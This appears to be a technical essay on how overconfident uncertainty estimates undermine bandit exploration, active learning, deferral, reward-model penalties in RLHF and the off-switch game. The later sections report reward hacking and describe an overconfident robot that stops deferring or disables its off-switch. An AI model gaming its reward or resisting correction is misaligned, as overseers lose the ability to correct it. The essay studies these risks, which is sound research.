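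Setting a minimum width is simpler, but its effect depends on the decision rule. If engineers add the same constant to every stated deviation, UCB makes the same choices as before, because every score rises equally. Thompson sampling's choices do change. If A and B both have a deviation of 0.025 and a predicted gap of 0.05, Thompson sampling shows B in about 8% of rounds. If B is truly worse by that much, this loses about 3,900 clicks per million rounds.

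### Inflating the posterior in Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling often draws the weights from an inflated posterior, which has the same mean but a standard deviation $\iota$ times larger. This is meant to correct the problem described earlier, in which small errors in $d$ weights add up and underestimate the best action's reward by $\sqrt d$ stated standard deviations. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) explains that the random displacement Thompson sampling adds to the weights is about as long as the error but points in a random direction, so it usually moves the best action's predicted reward by only about one stated standard deviation.

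Multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of weights, reduces the shortfall that a draw has to make up, measured in standard deviations. With 100 weights, the posterior becomes ten times wider, so the draw has to make up only one standard deviation instead of ten, which happens in 16% of rounds.

Such an unlucky alignment can come from the learner's own choices. In the first example by Hamidi and Bayati, the learner observes two weights once each, then chooses which one to observe again. Because it tends to choose the one that looks better, a wrong assumption about the noise or the prior gives the estimates a small average bias. After repeating this for many pairs of weights, the learner chooses between an action that combines all the biases and an action with zero reward. The zero-reward action reveals nothing about the weights, so the learner keeps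 choosing it and its regret grows linearly.

Inflating the posterior causes extra exploration when the original posterior was adequate. The best general guarantee on regret rises from about $d\sqrt T$ with a correct prior to $d\sqrt{dT}$ in the worst case, a factor of $\sqrt d$, or 10 with 100 weights. Hamidi and Bayati show that much less inflation is enough when the best actions are sufficiently varied.

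Multiplying the stated deviation by a constant also doesn't stop overconfidence from growing. Suppose B's stated deviation is 0.01 and its prediction is 0.05 too low to compete with A. Multiplying the deviation by five raises B's chance of being chosen in each round from 0.00003% to 16%. But if 100 times as much data on other articles shrinks the stated deviation to 0.001, the inflated deviation is only 0.005, which leaves B ten inflated deviations behind.

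### Exploring without relying on the error bars

The simplest protection is to pick an action at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise take the one with the highest prediction. This doesn't correct the error bars, but it works even when nobody knows why they are wrong.

Suppose the two-article site does this in 1% of rounds, so it shows B in 0.5%. If B is 0.05 worse than A, the site loses 250 clicks per million rounds. If B is 0.10 better but the model's low estimate of B has the weight of 2,500 observations, the site needs 1,250 tries of B to correct the ranking, which takes 250,000 rounds and loses about 25,000 clicks. This correction is slow, but the loss then nearly stops, whereas a site that never tries B loses 100,000 clicks per million rounds.

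Random exploration is much less efficient with many actions. With 1,000 articles, the same 1% gives each article only about 10 random showings per million rounds. Reducing the random share over time wastes fewer rounds but slows the correction further. With a share of $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, the two-article site would need about 1.6 million rounds to give B its 1,250 tries.

Zahavy and Mannor compared random exploration with Thompson sampling on a task of predicting star ratings from the text of phone reviews. Thompson sampling with a Bayesian last layer scored 3,156, against 2,964 for the best rate of random exploration. They tested only rates from 10% to 100%, and 10% did best, so a rate of 1% might have narrowed the gap.

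Randomized prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, address the problem that an ensemble's members may all agree about an action they have never tried. Each member $i$ predicts

$$f_i(x) = g_i(x) + \beta\, p_i(x),$$

where $p_i$ is a network with random weights that never change, $g_i$ is an ordinary network, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts $g_i$ so that the sum fits the data. Where there is data, $g_i$ learns to cancel the random function. Elsewhere it may not, and the members disagree.

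If all members would have predicted 0.45 for B, and the random functions shift their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.10, about 31% of members will predict more than 0.50. A learner that picks a random member each round will then soon try B. In a linear model, this procedure gives exact draws from the Bayesian posterior, provided training also adds fresh noise to the outcomes and penalises the weights of $g_i$ in line with the prior.

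An untrained random network hasn't learned to ignore an article's length, so this method could also help with feature collapse. But if $g_i$ cancels the random function on short articles, it may also cancel that function on long ones, depending on how $g_i$ extrapolates. None of the wheel-bandit comparisons above tests this method. The method requires one extra network evaluation per member and a choice of $\beta$.

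### Recalibration needs data on the neglected actions

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. For error bars, the simplest version multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same constant, chosen to give the held-out outcomes the highest probability. This takes little compute and can correct general overconfidence on inputs like those in the held-out set.

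For a bandit, the held-out set usually comes from the same log as the training data. Suppose the two-article site sets aside 100,000 visits, and all of them showed A. B's stated deviation doesn't affect the probability of those outcomes, so the score is the same whether that deviation is 0.01 or 0.20. If A's error bars are correct, the best constant is 1, and B's estimate stays 15 deviations from the truth, even with a larger held-out set from the same policy.

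Weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection, a common statistical correction for unrepresentative samples, also fails here. Thompson sampling with a deviation of 0.01 tries B about once in 3.5 million rounds, so a single click or non-click would get a weight of about 3.5 million. If UCB never tries B, there are no observations of B to weight.

Even actions that appear in the log can look worse than they are. Hamidi and Bayati cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that many bandit algorithms underestimate average rewards in this way. Suppose B's true click rate is 0.5, and the site tries it once, then a second time only if the first visitor clicked. If the first visitor doesn't click, the recorded rate stays at 0 because no second trial can raise it, but if they do click, the second trial can lower it. The recorded click rate therefore averages 0.375.

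Image classifiers show a similar limitation. Kristiadi and colleagues found that using ordinary validation images to choose the scale of their added variance tended to leave the network overconfident away from the training data. Adding artificial noise images to the tuning improved detection of unfamiliar images but slightly worsened calibration on familiar ones. Using held-out data to rescale an ordinary network's confidence barely changed its detection of unfamiliar images on three of four data sets.

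A website can get suitable held-out data by choosing articles at random for a small share of visitors. If it does so for 1% of a million visits, about 5,000 of them see B. The site can then estimate B's click rate to within about 0.007, which is easily precise enough to show that the true rate is 0.60 rather than the predicted 0.45. It can use the same visits to correct the prediction, which is better than widening B's error bar.

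## Other systems that act on their own uncertainty

Suppose a system asks a person for help whenever the stated standard deviation of its prediction exceeds 0.05. If it uses a Bayesian last layer with 100 features and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the features-over-observations law gives an average stated standard deviation of $5/\sqrt N$ after $N$ observations. On typical inputs, the system therefore stops asking after about 10,000 observations, regardless of its actual error.

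If the features are correct, the system stops querying at the right time, because the typical error has also fallen to 0.05. But if the features leave a lasting gap of 0.2 between the best fit and the truth, the system still stops at 10,000 observations, when the typical error is 0.21. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 only delays this until 250,000 observations.

A system that asks about a fixed share of cases, such as the most uncertain 10%, never stops asking. If all its uncertainty estimates shrink by the same factor, it still picks the same cases, because their order doesn't change. But if it is more overconfident about some cases than others, the ones it has misjudged may never reach the top 10%.

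### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose which examples people label next, usually those with the widest error bars. Only the order of the error bars matters, so overconfidence does harm only when it changes that order. Feature collapse can do this by giving an unusual article the same narrow error bar as common ones, so nobody labels it.

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained graph neural networks to predict the formation energy of materials, which indicates how stable a compound is. They left every compound containing fluorine out of the training data. The average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on new compounds of the kinds seen in training and 1.09 on fluorine compounds, about 30 times larger. Error bars from an ensemble of five networks were too short to reach the true values. When they left out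 iron compounds instead, the error on those was only 0.064.

They then added fluorine compounds to the training set, choosing either the most uncertain ones or a random selection. Random selection did at least as well until they had added about 20% of the available compounds, or about 50% when the uncertainty came from varying the weights of a single trained network.

Recalibrating the error bars on familiar compounds didn't reliably help. One method multiplied them by a constant, which leaves their order unchanged. A more flexible correction, learned by a neural network, could change the order but didn't improve the selections. Two methods based on decision trees also failed to beat random selection on fluorine, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

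These results show that poor uncertainty estimates can make active learning useless, but they aren't evidence that growing training data causes the problem. Dale and colleagues didn't vary the number of familiar compounds, and the failure was worst when the model had seen few fluorine compounds.

A search can also concentrate on one region for reasons that are hard to diagnose. Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, used deep kernel learning to decide where a microscope should take its next slow measurement. When the rule was to measure the most uncertain point, the measurements clustered in part of the sample over 300 steps, even though the model never received the coordinates. The interesting behaviour may really have been concentrated there, or the search may have been trapped in one part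 of the learned feature space. Pratiush and colleagues say that an experimenter can't tell which while the experiment is running. A rule that favoured unusual measurements covered the sample more evenly, though the two rules ended with similar prediction errors. Without a comparison of the model's uncertainty estimates with its errors, we can't tell whether overconfidence played a part.

Labels are especially expensive when they are human judgements. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, and used the disagreement among its members to choose which pairs to label. This did not significantly improve results on real human data. On synthetic data, where they knew the exact amount of randomness, disagreement predicted errors moderately well, and larger ensembles did better.

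*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) instead applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a preference model, which has about 512 weights, and uses the result to choose questions for people. This design is exposed to the features-over-observations law, because the last layer stays the same size while the data set keeps growing. If most comparisons are close to a coin flip, each outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the average stated deviation of a predicted probability is

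$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{512}{N}} .$$

It reaches 0.05 after about 51,000 comparisons, even if the features miss something people care about. This figure is calculated from the formula, and the paper's experiments may never reach that many comparisons.

In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) estimate the calibration error on unlabelled examples and prioritise those where it is highest, before considering the network's uncertainty. They report lower calibration error and better accuracy than with other selection rules. But they extrapolate their estimates of calibration error from labelled examples, so these are likely to be least reliable for examples unlike any of the labelled ones.

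### Abstaining and handing over

A selective predictor answers when its uncertainty is low, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person or a slower method. Overconfidence makes it answer cases when it should have abstained or passed them to another decision-maker.

The benefit of handing over uncertain cases depends on how well uncertainty predicts errors. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), an ensemble of five models predicted which of two answers a reference judge would prefer, and was wrong 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 8.0% in the tenth of cases where the models disagreed least and 40.6% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Handing over the latter tenth would lower the error rate on the remaining cases only to 22.5%. If every case handed over were an error, the rate would fall to 15.9%.

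Agreement can be misleading even among models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. A system that consulted a person only when the models disagreed would ask about 681 items and still let those 29 errors through. If the models had made their mistakes independently, unanimous errors would have been extremely rare. (Some of the 29 may be ambiguous, since the sample deliberately included items that had divided people.)

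In *Meta-Learning Multi-armed Bandits for Beam Tracking in 5G and 6G Networks*, Mattick, Yammine and colleagues (2025) built a system that chooses which of a fixed set of narrow beams a base station uses to send its signal to a moving phone. A neural network chooses the beam, and a second model uses the network's internal variances to predict whether that beam is outside the best five. If the second model predicts that it is, the station switches to a slower search through every beam.

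The table shows results for one base station, in simulations with weak obstacles. Signal strength is given as a percentage of what the best beam at each step would have provided. The last column is a rough estimate of what the same number of sweeps would achieve if made at random moments, assuming each sweep found the best beam and the other steps went as well as before.

| Number of beams | Signal without sweeps | Steps handed over | Signal with sweeps | Signal with random sweeps |
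|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 1% | 90% | 93% |
| 81 | 68% | 5% | 67% | 70% |
| 121 | 57% | 49% | 74% | 78% |

With 121 beams, the sweeps improved the signal considerably, but by less than the calculation predicted for random sweeps. With 81 beams, the network's choice was outside the best three in 25% of steps, but the system handed over only 5% of steps. Part of this gap is expected, because the second model looks for choices outside the best five. Still, a system whose network achieves only 68% of the possible signal should probably hand over more often.

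Mattick and colleagues offer another explanation for the disappointing results. The network never encountered sweeps during training, so the data from a sweep may confuse its later predictions. They suggest training the network with handing over as one of its options, with a penalty for choosing it.

They didn't test how the size of the training set affects deferral. The nearest evidence is Khan and Misri's message classifier, whose stated doubt fell faster than its error rate as its training set grew. A system that handed over messages above a fixed level of doubt would have handed over too few by the end. But the extra training updates, not the extra data, seem to have caused the overconfidence. More training data could plausibly make deferral fail, but no experiment described here has isolated that effect.

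### Penalising doubtful rewards

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Some answers score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, and training can make such answers more common, a problem called reward hacking.

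One defence is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive its size by imagining an adversary who can replace the reward model's stated distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The worst case for an answer is then

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,p)\bigr\} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

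and if $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and deviation $s$, this equals

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta} .$$

The penalty disappears when $\beta$ is very large, because the adversary can change almost nothing. When $\beta$ is close to zero, an ensemble's reward becomes the lowest score that any member gives.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the reward model predicts 1.0 for a plain answer and 1.5 for a padded one. The plain answer has a deviation of 0.1, so its penalised reward is 0.95. If the padded answer has a deviation of 0.5, its penalised reward is 0.25 and the plain answer wins. If the model underestimates that deviation as 0.1, the padded answer's penalised reward is 1.45 and it wins. Making the deviation five times too small makes the penalty 25 times too small. If more data shrinks the deviation as $1/\sqrt N$ without correcting the predicted reward, the penalty shrinks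 as $1/N$.

A bandit learner corrects its overestimate of an action by trying the action and seeing the actual reward. Here, the language model's reward is the prediction itself, so unless people label its new answers, overestimates go uncorrected and training keeps pushing the model towards the overrated answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. In one task they generated many summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger reward model then compared it with a summary from the original language model:

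| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

These results use the plain average of the five scores, which was usually among the best rules. Subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty made little difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging out separate errors.

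Averaging an ensemble of reward models did not remove every error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of each ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between members could not reveal the errors. This probably happened because training moved the outputs far from the human data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

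Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem with a simple model. Each of $J$ judges makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is the judge's own. If these parts are independent,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u) .$$

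The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. If five judges' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, their scores differ from their mean by about 0.09, whether or not they share an error. Their average is typically off by 0.04 with no shared error, and by about 0.205 with a shared error of standard deviation 0.2.

Detecting an error that all the judges share requires information beyond their scores, such as human labels or a program that checks the answers. If an answer's true quality changed by some amount and every judge's error on it changed by the opposite amount, the scores would stay the same.

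Searching for high scores makes the shared error worse. If $v$ is the variance of the average error, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of $K$ answers is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

apart from any error that affects all answers to the same question equally. With 64 answers, this limit is 0.13 for the judges without a shared error and 0.59 for the others.

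Afrin and Shihab also used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A rule that penalised disagreement among the judges chose a correct answer to 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain average and 44 for a perfect judge. This is a small test because the language model that produced the answers was weak, but the penalty left most of the gap to a perfect judge.

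Longer training can also expose the shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model against several evaluators. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and later fell, while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

More human comparisons could widen the gap between disagreement and error. Suppose the added comparisons reduce the five judges' own errors from 0.1 to 0.01 but include no examples of the answers that cause the shared error. Disagreement then falls tenfold, while the typical error of the average falls only from 0.205 to 0.200. This is an inference from the formulas. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the size of the reward models but not the number of comparisons, and found that models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best answers at every size.

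*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) stops the members of its reward ensemble from converging on one solution by adding a penalty of $\zeta\lVert\phi_k - \tilde\phi_k\rVert^2$ when member $k$'s weights $\phi_k$ move away from a reference point $\tilde\phi_k$. The rest of the training loss is an average over examples, so with a constant $\zeta$ the penalty stays equally strong as the data grows. The ensemble can then keep some disagreement indefinitely, though its members may still share an error.

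### Accepting correction

Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that doesn't know the value $U$ of a possible action to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive.

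If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with a positive mean $m$ and deviation $s$, deferring to a perfectly rational human improves on acting at once by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - m = s\,\varphi(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s),$$

which is the expected improvement formula from Bayesian optimization, applied to the option of doing nothing. The gain is never negative, but it vanishes as $s$ goes to zero.

People also make mistakes. The table assumes that $m = 0.1$ and that the human makes the wrong decision 1% of the time.

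| Robot's stated deviation | Gain from a perfect human's veto | Loss from human mistakes | Better choice, by the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0012 | Defer |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Act |
| 0.02 | 0.000000001 | 0.0010 | Act |

If its deviation follows the $5/\sqrt N$ rule from the start of this section, the robot stops deferring after about 7,400 observations. That is reasonable if its estimate is as accurate as the deviation implies. But if the action's true value is −0.2 and the robot's features can't represent the reason, the robot no longer defers to a human who would have prevented the harm 99% of the time.

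Overconfidence also changes how the robot interprets a correction. If the human reaches for the switch when the robot's deviation is 0.10, the robot should conclude with 95% probability that the action is bad. If the deviation is 0.02, it should conclude with more than 99.99% probability that the human has made a mistake. Further corrections can shift this belief, but the robot's model of human preferences limits how far.

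Later papers have extended the game to less ideal conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The belief needn't be accurate, so the analysis covers robots that are confidently wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch. With a human who sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty. The same argument applies to a model that computes its uncertainty but gets a value close to zero.

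These results prove that confidence can remove the incentive to defer in idealised games. The idea that growing data would make a real system this confident while its error remained is an inference from how the system computes its uncertainty.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds explicit shutdown instructions to the game. The robot can act, defer, block its own shutdown or cause it. Under the paper's requirements, the robot must neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and its preferences about shutdown must be independent of its preferences about other actions. If a robot met these requirements, growing confidence about its task wouldn't by itself weaken its reason to obey a shutdown instruction.
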